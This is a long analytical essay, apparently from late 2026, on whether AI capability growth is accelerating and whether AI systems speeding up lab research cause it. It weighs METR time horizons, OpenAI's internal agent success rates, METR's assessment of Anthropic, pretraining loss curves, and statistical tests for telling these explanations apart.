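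Improvements in how often agents notice and repair their own mistakes could have a similar effect. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs a share c of them, and any unrepaired mistake ruins the task. The length of task it completes half the time is then about 0.69/(0.01(1 − c)) steps. If c rises by ten percentage points a year from 50% to 90%, task length grows from 139 steps to 173, 231, 347 and 693. That is growth of 25% in the first year and 100% in the fourth, which is faster than exponential, even though the agent still makes a mistake on 1% of steps and no AI has done any research.

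This growth would end if the last mistakes were much harder to notice. If c stopped rising at 90%, repair would have made the tasks agents can complete ten times as long, and any further growth would have to come from making fewer mistakes. Until then, a shrinking doubling time could come entirely from better error correction. Showing that AI progress speeds up further progress would also require evidence that AI helped labs find those improvements sooner.

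## Whether progress on benchmarks carries over to real work

METR and Epoch AI mostly test models on tasks that a program can grade, for example by running an agent's code and checking the output. Much paid work can't be checked this way, or takes months to judge. Labs also train models on gradable tasks, because reinforcement learning needs a fast and accurate signal of which outputs were good. The charts may therefore cover the tasks at which models are strongest and improving fastest. Epoch AI gives this warning about the accelerations it found.

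*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives two more reasons why benchmark scores can overstate models' abilities. Designers often set a benchmark's difficulty to separate new models from old ones, so the scores don't show how models compare with people. Labs also sometimes train for a particular benchmark, as schools teach to an exam.

AI models can be worse at real work than at benchmarks and still improve equally fast at both. Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that people who call AI progress narrow often confuse a low level with slow growth. At the latest pace, METR's time horizon grows tenfold a year. If the time horizon on real work were always a tenth of METR's, it would stay one year behind. If it doubled only half as often, it would grow 3.2-fold a year, and the lag would get longer every year.

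### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents

Some of the best public data on real work come from inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often coding agents complete, without human help, the research tasks that staff give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the results.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
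|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

Both the length and the outcome of these tasks are estimates. OpenAI explained its method in an earlier report, published in September with the same main title. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which reintroduces some of the problem with benchmarks, because the remaining tasks have results that are easier to check. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the results of the two reports don't form a single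 series.

Agents do much better with a little help. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months included at least one human intervention, so counting those tasks more than doubles the success rate. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks of up to a few days, even though agents working alone fail most tasks that take a person an afternoon. Human help partly explains this difference, because OpenAI's definition of an intern includes human direction.

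### What researchers choose to delegate

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. A benchmark avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

The two kinds of work above show how large this effect could be. Suppose researchers delegated only these two, and agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving tasks. If monitoring went from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

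There is some evidence for a shift in this direction. OpenAI found that the amount of text agents produced while monitoring training runs grew notably between January and August. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower success rates. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of that effect, since a three-hour task that requires a new idea is harder than three hours of routine debugging. The bias could therefore be upward or downward.

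The data also leave out work that researchers never delegate. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what agents did. The 46% success rate applies only to tasks that someone thought worth giving to an agent. Agents would probably do worse on a random sample of research work.

### Naam's comparison with the charts

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that such data contradict the forecasts people make from METR's chart. He compares horizons at 80% success on work inside OpenAI and Google with horizons inferred from benchmarks. The Google data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in October 2026. For the same models, the inferred horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario is further off, by factors of 111 and 114.

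Naam also infers a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Multiplying those by 33 and 41 respectively gives the horizons inferred for the same models, about 6.6 and 6.2 hours.

| 80% time horizon | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
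| On internal work | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Inferred from benchmarks, same models | 6.6 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Inferred from benchmarks, best models on 1 September | 26.7 hours | 26.7 hours |

Naam infers horizons by converting a model's score on the Epoch index into hours, using the relationship between index scores and METR's horizons. Ho and colleagues' formula, one version of that relationship, is exponential, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in hours. METR considers even its direct measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

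METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra, a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, allows a check that doesn't use the index. For earlier models, the 80% horizon was 0.10 (Claude Opus 4.6) to 0.18 (GPT-5) times the 50% horizon, which would put GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon at 4 to 7 hours. Naam's 6.6 hours is in that range, but 26.7 hours looks too long, because even with GPT-5's ratio it would require a 50% horizon of 146 hours. The ratios of 33 and 41 are therefore more believable than those of 133 and 177.

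We can also roughly check the 12 minutes for OpenAI. If we place the two groups of tasks at their geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw the kind of curve METR uses through October's success rates of 46% and 35%, the curve reaches 80% at about 16 minutes. So Naam's internal figure is reasonable too, although it describes tasks far shorter than those in the table of success rates.

### Could something else explain the gap?

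Naam's article responds to three objections, one of which is that some of the tasks people give agents are impossible. A researcher may ask for a bug fix when the fault is in someone else's system, or for a speed-up that the hardware doesn't allow. METR tries to use tasks that have a solution, so the agents it tests rarely face impossible ones.

Impossible tasks can greatly shorten the measured 80% horizon. If 20% of tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds on only 80% of them, so its horizon at any higher success rate is zero. With METR's curve and GPT-5's slope, an agent with a true 80% horizon of 6.6 hours would appear to have a 12-minute horizon if 19% of its tasks were impossible. In principle, this could explain the whole 33-fold gap.

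A 19% share of impossible tasks can't explain the results on longer tasks, though. With that share, the same agent should complete 89% of possible tasks at 2.8 hours, or 72% of all tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed 46%. Impossible tasks would explain the results only if they made up almost half of the two-to-four-hour tasks and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour ones. They probably account for some of the gap at 80%, but agents also seem to be much less capable on OpenAI's work than on METR's tasks.

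An error in the Epoch index is unlikely to explain the 33-fold gap in the horizon. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, the index would have to be off by 0.95 units, which is nearly the whole distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the check with GPT-6 Astra gives a gap of 20- to 37-fold without using the index. Differences in how human time is measured could matter more. METR timed people who were new to each task. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the project, a two-hour job at OpenAI might count as much longer on METR's scale, and the agents' horizon on real work would be longer than 12 minutes.

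The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that published data. This would affect the comparison with the best models on 1 September, but not the one that uses the same models on both sides. Anthropic has released less detail. It estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Some of the ratings behind the estimate come from Claude itself. The increase is very fast, but the estimates can't be converted into a time horizon or compared with OpenAI's success rates.

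### Whether the gap is widening

Naam's more important claim is that the gap keeps growing. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend or AI 2027 would predict. If so, the horizon on real work is shorter than on benchmarks and is also growing more slowly.

The answer depends on which success rate we use. The next table applies the same rough calculation to OpenAI's March and October figures.

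| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The two rows differ because the 50% horizon rose much more than the 80% horizon. Success on the longer tasks rose proportionally more than on the shorter ones, from 13% to 35%, which made the curve shallower. The 50% figures are more reliable because October's 46% success rate is close to 50%, while no success rate in the data is near 80%. Each curve has only two points, so a modest change in the tasks researchers delegated could alter both doubling times.

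At a 50% success rate, progress on real work still falls behind progress on METR's tasks, but much more slowly than in Naam's comparison. A doubling time of 5 months means growing about 5-fold a year, compared with 10-fold on METR's tasks, so the ratio between the two would roughly double each year.

METR's older measurements show the same lag in calendar time. The March horizon of 51 minutes is close to what Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved on METR's tasks in February 2025, 13 months earlier. The October horizon is close to that of o3, released in April 2025, 18 months earlier. By these figures, agents are improving quickly at real research tasks, but a forecaster who applied METR's chart to such work would predict each advance one to two years too early. The lag grew by about five months between March and October, so it may not stay constant.

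### Developers' speed and usable code

In a 2025 trial, METR also measured whether AI helps experienced programmers on their own projects. Sixteen open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer on those tasks than on the ones without AI. The best models at the time already had time horizons of an hour or more on METR's benchmark tasks, so good benchmark results did not yet mean faster work for these developers.

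A follow-up with newer models gave a different result. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, concludes that AI now probably speeds developers up by a material amount. But METR also considers this type of trial unreliable now, because some developers refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study. They expected AI to make the work faster and didn't want to risk having to do it by hand.

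Suppose each of a developer's tasks takes an hour without AI, and AI cuts half of them to 20 minutes but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is a third of the working time. If the developer withholds from the trial every task on which AI helps, the trial shows no saving. The real speed-up was therefore probably larger than the raw data suggested.

Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. If three agents work in parallel and each spends two hours on a task that would take the developer one hour alone, each task takes twice as long, but the developer finishes three hours' worth of work in two. METR is looking at other methods, such as analysing records of agents' sessions.

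A separate METR study from March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, found that many pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) that pass the benchmark's automated tests would not be merged into main, the official version of a project. The people who maintain a project can reject code that passes the tests for other reasons. For example, it may be hard to read or break something the tests don't cover.

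This lowers the level of useful performance, but not necessarily its growth rate. If maintainers always rejected half of the passing solutions, a rise in the pass rate from 30% to 60% would raise the usable rate from 15% to 30%, so both would double. The growth rates would differ only if the rejected share changed as models improved. That share could rise if labs trained models mainly to pass tests, or fall if better models also wrote cleaner code.

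### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November 2026 update included tasks from AI research that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The result for evaluation design is striking because the models Kinniment and colleagues tested can do a week's worth of programming. It is good evidence that the models' ability to design evaluations is low, at least by the standards of METR's staff, who do this professionally. It doesn't show whether that ability is growing, because a count of useful designs doesn't distinguish a nearly useful design from a hopeless one. The count could stay at zero through several generations of improving models and then rise quickly.

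OpenAI's researchers described a similar weakness in interviews for the November report, criticizing agents' research judgment and complaining of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they also said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

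Epoch AI's staff tested models on their own jobs, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Hong and colleagues report that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A report that meets two thirds of the criteria may still need a lot of work before publication. In an earlier attempt to automate one researcher's job, AI had failed every task. The tasks differ, so we can't calculate a growth rate from the two results, but they fit with rapid improvement on work that a program can't easily grade.

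Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. Todd argues that tasks differ by degree in how easily they can be checked, so labs can still train models on those with slow or noisy feedback, though it takes longer. Some of what models learn from mathematics and code also carries over. If current trends continue for four more years, Todd expects AI to be superhuman at many of these tasks.

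That estimate is close to the lag of one to two years in OpenAI's data, but those data cover tasks with a known outcome, so they are weak evidence about judgment. Todd also accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth testing, is especially important to whether AI progress speeds up further AI progress. If it improves slowly, AI could do most of the programming in a lab while people still limit the pace of research.

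### Mathematical research

The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026, with formal versions of many of the proofs and summaries of the model's reasoning. These were research manuscripts rather than answers to test questions, so they are some evidence that models' abilities extend beyond benchmarks.

These results are weaker evidence about work in general, because mathematics is unusually easy to check. A computer can verify a proof written in a formal language, however long it is, so an AI system can make thousands of failed attempts and keep the one that works. Without such verification, people have to find the mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others.

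Mathematicians also usually state a problem precisely before anyone tries to solve it. An agent in a research lab often gets a vaguer request, such as finding out why a model has become worse at following instructions, and may have to decide what would count as an answer. A failed attempt can take days of computing time, so the agent can't try a thousand ideas and keep the best.

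## Whether progress sped up in 2026, and whether AI caused it

By late 2026 agents were doing a good part of the work at AI labs. Capability compounds only if that work makes better models arrive sooner than they otherwise would. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most direct attempt to find out whether it does.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

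Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, which Anthropic also calculates for models it hasn't released. METR found that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Linear growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, so if the index is growing about twice as fast, the horizon's doubling time has roughly halved.

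| METR's estimate | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, other reasonable ways to analyse the data | none given | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same comparison with all developers' models | 1.4 | none given |
| Overall judgment | about 2 | about 1.3 to 3 |

The overall judgment applies only to well-specified tasks. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

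Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers speed up. Outsiders can therefore discuss the AECI trend but not most of what persuaded METR. Mowshowitz infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

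Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in mid-July may plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

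### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this is substantially uncertain. If progress is now twice as fast as before, the guess implies that without AI's help it would be 1.2 times as fast as before.

The obvious alternative explanation is that Anthropic used more chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But labs also use chips for experiments, and Tadepalli, who estimates AI's share of the acceleration at below half, attributes much of it to those experiments. Both could be right if Anthropic ran far more experiments without making its training runs grow any faster.

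The timing also counts against AI as the cause. Scores began to rise faster around October 2025, but improvements take time to reach a finished model. dprkay (2026) guesses in *dprkay's Shortform* that this delay is three to six months for advances in pretraining. Any agents that caused the October change would then date from spring and summer 2025, when the best public models had horizons of two to four hours and METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down.

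METR partly agrees with this, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. But if those factors still apply and AI's help added to them, growth should have sped up again during 2026. A single new trend line starting in October 2025 doesn't include a second acceleration. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and only recently became twice as fast. The scores are too noisy to rule this out.

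Anthropic's researchers don't agree on the cause either. dprkay notes that two of the eleven METR quoted mentioned hiring. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. One researcher favored a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

Estimates based on researchers' work instead of model scores tend to be lower. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If each line is worth as much as before, all of Kwa's economic models imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree, and the estimate is too high if AI writes longer code for the same job. Under Redwood Research's formula, doubling researchers' output makes algorithmic progress 1.46 times as fast. If algorithms provide two thirds of all progress, overall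 progress is about 1.3 times as fast.

*My picture of the present in AI*, from earlier in 2026, is more cautious still. It estimates that engineers worked 1.6 times as fast with AI but that overall progress was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of research and labor is one of several inputs. Agents have improved since both estimates, so neither refutes METR's figure for the autumn, but they do make it look high. If AI contributed 80% of a doubling in speed, then AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast. Under the same formula, that would require researchers to work about four times as fast.

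### One large jump, or a steeper line

Claude Mythos Preview, released in spring 2026, scored far above Anthropic's previous models and belongs to a larger model family than Opus. A larger model can raise the index once without making later models improve faster. A line fitted through scores that include such a jump is steeper, even if scores grew at the same rate before and after it.

Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone allow this reading. The unreleased models make it much less plausible, because they came after the jump and their scores kept rising quickly. The estimated speed-up was about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document, and rose to about 1.9 when the newest internal models were included.

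dprkay redrew METR's chart to test a mixture of the two explanations. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matches the points quite well. If the steeper slope begins ten weeks after the first Mythos model, to allow time for researchers to benefit from it, the figure is 1.69.

So even the rival reading includes a lasting acceleration of more than 60%. It mainly changes the forecast for the next year. If part of Mythos's score comes from its size, Anthropic can repeat that gain only by building an even larger model, and growth would be somewhat slower than the line through all the points predicts.

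When dprkay left out the Mythos models, however, the remaining models improved by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line's 27 to 29. The smaller models can't keep improving faster for long, because they would overtake the larger ones. dprkay suggests that they were catching up because they were trained on Mythos's outputs, though this probably explains only part of their faster growth. Fast growth among the smaller models is therefore poor evidence of how quickly the best models will improve.

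### Two companies that sped up once each

Another objection is that Anthropic's progress did double in speed, but from an older cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) breaks down the public Epoch index by company. Most of the 2024 doubling in the overall rate of progress came from OpenAI, at about the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate shows no such change in 2024 but about doubled in late 2025, with a roughly straight trend before and after.

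Nobody credits coding agents with the first acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that the second could have the same cause as the first, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic would have adopted later. If AI speeding up AI research had driven both accelerations, the best score should now be rising about four times as fast as before 2024, but it isn't.

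This reading also fits METR's lower figure for all developers. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that OpenAI doubled its pace from 8 to 16 points a year in 2024, and Anthropic doubled its pace from 11 to 22 in late 2025. When Anthropic takes the lead, the industry's best score goes from rising 16 points a year to rising 22, only 1.4 times as fast.

A change of leader can look like acceleration, as it did with revenue. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Growth in the total sped up because Anthropic's share of it increased.

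METR saw internal data that nostalgebraist didn't, including figures on reinforcement learning, and still credited AI with most of the current acceleration. The public scores alone fit a late switch to reasoning training about as well as they fit AI-driven research. A late switch would leave Anthropic's new slope constant, while strong feedback from AI-driven research should make it steeper again.

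### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

If AI causes the acceleration, labs that have better agents and use them more should speed up more. OpenAI tracks its own index, the "OpenAI ECI". In its November report, it treats this index, lines of code changed and the number of experiments as outputs of research. In September OpenAI wrote that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. It added that overall progress would probably not keep pace with those numbers, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

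The scores of two models released a few months apart are almost useless for measuring the growth rate. On the public index, GPT-6 Astra scored 4 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out about three months earlier. That is 16 points a year, close to the 16.6 that Epoch AI estimates for the best models since reasoning training began. But Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the two OpenAI scores have errors of that size, the growth rate between them could be anywhere from zero to nearly 40 points a year.

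Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. According to Decrypt, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But at the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International. The index is better evidence than his remark because it is a measurement, though Argon's high score could be the start of a new trend.

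The difference between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is what we would expect if agents drive progress. *My picture of the present in AI* had already guessed that Google's speed-up was much lower because its models were worse at coding and at acting as agents. But the difference is weak evidence, because three companies are a small sample and they also differ in their hiring, their computing budgets and when they adopted new training methods.

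### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Loss is a separate test because it doesn't depend on benchmarks or reinforcement learning. Pachocki's chart, published on 22 November, gives the loss of 13 OpenAI models on the company's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

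Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined straight lines to the chart, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. The fitted line falls about seven times as fast after February 2026 as before. Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's next range would take about five or six months at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old one.

OpenAI's change was sevenfold and Anthropic's twofold, but much of OpenAI's comes from how slow its progress was before. Mowshowitz observes that, except for the larger model GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 was almost entirely in later training stages and the move to reasoning models. When OpenAI improved pretraining again, starting with GPT-5.3, it may have made several years' worth of gains at once.

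A rough calculation supports this. Since GPT-4, the loss has fallen from 0.91 to 0.76, which is 0.835 times its earlier value. Under Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 law, where loss falls as compute to the power −0.050, that takes about 37 times as much compute. GPT-6 Astra's training run used about 47 times as much as GPT-4's, so extra compute alone might explain the whole fall, even though it happened quickly. However, the exponent comes from other text and much smaller models, and the law assumes that loss can keep falling toward zero. If loss has a floor above zero, the same fall would take more compute or better methods. Still, without a more precise law, it would be premature to attribute the steep part of the curve to AI systems doing research.

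Some of the flat part could be an artifact of a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the new tokenizer needs 10% fewer tokens for the same code. Each token then covers more code, so a model that predicts the code equally well has an 11% higher loss per token. An improvement in loss from 0.91 to 0.82 would not show on the chart. Correcting for this would make the earlier decline faster and the change in 2026 smaller.

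Ord also raised the concern that recent models do better on a test made of code because they train on more code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that the choice between code, web text and other material made little difference to the relationship between loss and capability in open models. This only partly answers Ord's concern, because OpenAI's private training mix may have shifted more. OpenAI also acknowledges that it used a small amount of test text.

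Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, and it also falls over time. However, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes that only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Even the slopes are not entirely reliable. One of Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss is that a developer could easily change the number by altering the training recipe or the test format.

### Equal loss, different ability

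If better pretraining were the main source of progress, OpenAI's index scores should have stood still while its loss did. They rose steeply. Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models show how loosely the two measures are connected:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

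GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's scores also rose without much improvement in text prediction, though with a less obvious change of method. oaoage reports nearly the same loss for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which score 130, 133 and 140. They came out over about eight months, so the index rose at 15 points a year. That is about as fast as Anthropic's overall trend before October 2025, estimated by dividing its recent 29 points a year by METR's 1.9.

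Ivanov measured this kind of progress more systematically, in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The sample was 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from the loss of its base model and its release date:

index score = a + b × loss + c × date

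The yearly gain at fixed loss, c, was 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so progress that doesn't show up in loss was 52% as fast as overall progress, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores. Most changes to the method hardly altered the result, although looking at a single lab's models could alter it more.

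The 52% is a share of the open-weight trend, which is slower than the trend for the best models overall. It also excludes the one-time gain from introducing reasoning, because every model in the sample already reasons. That gain helped lift OpenAI's score by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. Ivanov isn't sure how well the figure applies to closed models. If it does, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, and loss leaves out about half of what has recently driven capability.

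It is still unclear why OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend in 2026 while indices showed no break close to that size. In a note on 5 December, METR suggested that models may differ in how well they use extra output, the additional text they write while working through a problem. A model that predicts text less well but reasons well at length can make up for much of that weakness on a benchmark that allows long answers.

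GPT-6 Astra's results without written reasoning fit this explanation. Its time horizon without written reasoning far exceeded the testers' forecast, much as loss broke from its trend, while the ordinary time horizon stayed much closer to its own trend. This evidence is a rough estimate from one model. If the explanation is right, OpenAI may be able to make further gains by training its better base models to use long reasoning more effectively.

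### Telling a jump, a steeper slope and accelerating feedback apart

Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year until October 2025 and then gains 29 points in the next twelve months, roughly as AECI did. At least four histories could produce that gain. First, growth might have stayed at 15 points a year apart from a single jump of 14 points in April 2026. Second, the index might have jumped by about 9 points and then grown by 24.5 points a year, which is dprkay's 1.63 times the old rate. Third, it might have risen by a steady 29 points a year from October 2025. Fourth, feedback might have kept raising the growth rate, which would start at 15 points a year and more than triple each year.

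| Points gained since October 2025 | Jump only | Jump and milder slope | Steeper slope | Accelerating feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 25 | 23 | 22 | 18 |
| October 2026 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| January 2027 | 33 | 35 | 36 | 44 |
| April 2027 | 37 | 41 | 44 | 63 |
| October 2027 | 44 | 53 | 58 | 125 |

Feedback this strong would be unmistakable by spring 2027, and one or two good models would be enough to show it. Weaker feedback is much harder to detect. If each round of improvement speeds up the next only in proportion, the time horizon grows exponentially and the index rises in a straight line, so this compounding looks the same as a steeper slope.

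The next table estimates how many new models we would need for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result on each distinction. We assume that the models are evenly spaced, that their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points (about what Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro implies), and that the competing explanation's slope is known exactly.

| What the scores must separate | Over six months | Over one year | Over two years |
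|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or 29 points a year | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 24.5 or 29 points a year | about 70 | 17 | 2 |
| A constant slope, or one that steepens by 20% a year | about 13,000 | about 800 | about 50 |

The first row is achievable, and the internal models that METR saw already provide much of the evidence it requires. The second will take a year or two. No lab will release enough models to settle the third within a year. Waiting helps far more than extra releases do, because the gap between two lines with different slopes grows in proportion to time, and the gap between a straight line and a curve grows with the square of time.

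In practice the numbers would be higher, because the old slope is uncertain and models from one family can share the same error. Trying many break dates and keeping the best one also makes a convincing bend more likely to appear by chance. Held-out data, which Epoch AI uses to compare curves, would help Anthropic guard against this too.

The index could also make a curved trend in capability look straight. dprkay points out that benchmark designers respond to progress by making harder tests, and that labs train for the tests. Either practice might have this effect.

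Even if an index clearly kept steepening, the cause might be researchers adopting AI quickly rather than the AI getting better. At OpenAI, dprkay notes, AI use by the 90th-percentile researcher roughly doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to about $7,500 a day. At that pace, it would reach $240,000 a day in less than six months, after five more doublings. OpenAI's real cost may be a tenth of that, but it still couldn't keep doubling for long. Part of the acceleration in 2026 may therefore come from a rapid rise in AI use that labs can afford only once. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly measuring how much research AI performs and how a lab divides its compute, which would make it easier to separate such a rise from improvement in the models.

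## How earlier extrapolations turned out

It will take at least another year of scores to tell some of these histories apart, but forecasts from 2025 and early 2026 can already be compared with what happened. Most of the forecasts based on trends were too low.

### Projecting the March 2025 trend to late 2026

When METR first published its chart in March 2025, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of 59 minutes. GPT-6 Astra came out about 19 months after it. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the projection for GPT-6 Astra's release date is

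59 minutes × 2^(19/7) = 387 minutes,

or about 6.5 hours. METR's latest measurement is about 40 hours, six times as long. The seven-month trend wouldn't have reached 40 hours until spring 2028, so AI got there about a year and a half early.

Extrapolating from METR's fitted line instead of from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a horizon of slightly under 6 hours. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, gives a range of 5 to 11 hours. The miss is therefore too large to be explained by uncertainty in the slope. But if METR's experts overestimated how long the new long tasks take by a factor of 4, the true horizon would be about 10 hours, just inside the range.

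METR noted in 2025 that the horizon might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. That estimate relied on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post from the same year, "irresponsibly" (its own word) extended both rates towards 2030. At four months per doubling, it projected that AI would do month-long software tasks by the end of 2027.

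The next table shows the horizon projected to September 2026 using five fits. The first two projections start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other three start from Claude Opus 4.5 and use fits that METR published in January 2026.

| Fit | Doubling time | Projection for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 6.5 hours |
| 2025, models since 2024 | 4 months | 26 hours |
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 16 hours |
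| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 27 hours |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 57 hours |
| Measured | | about 40 hours |

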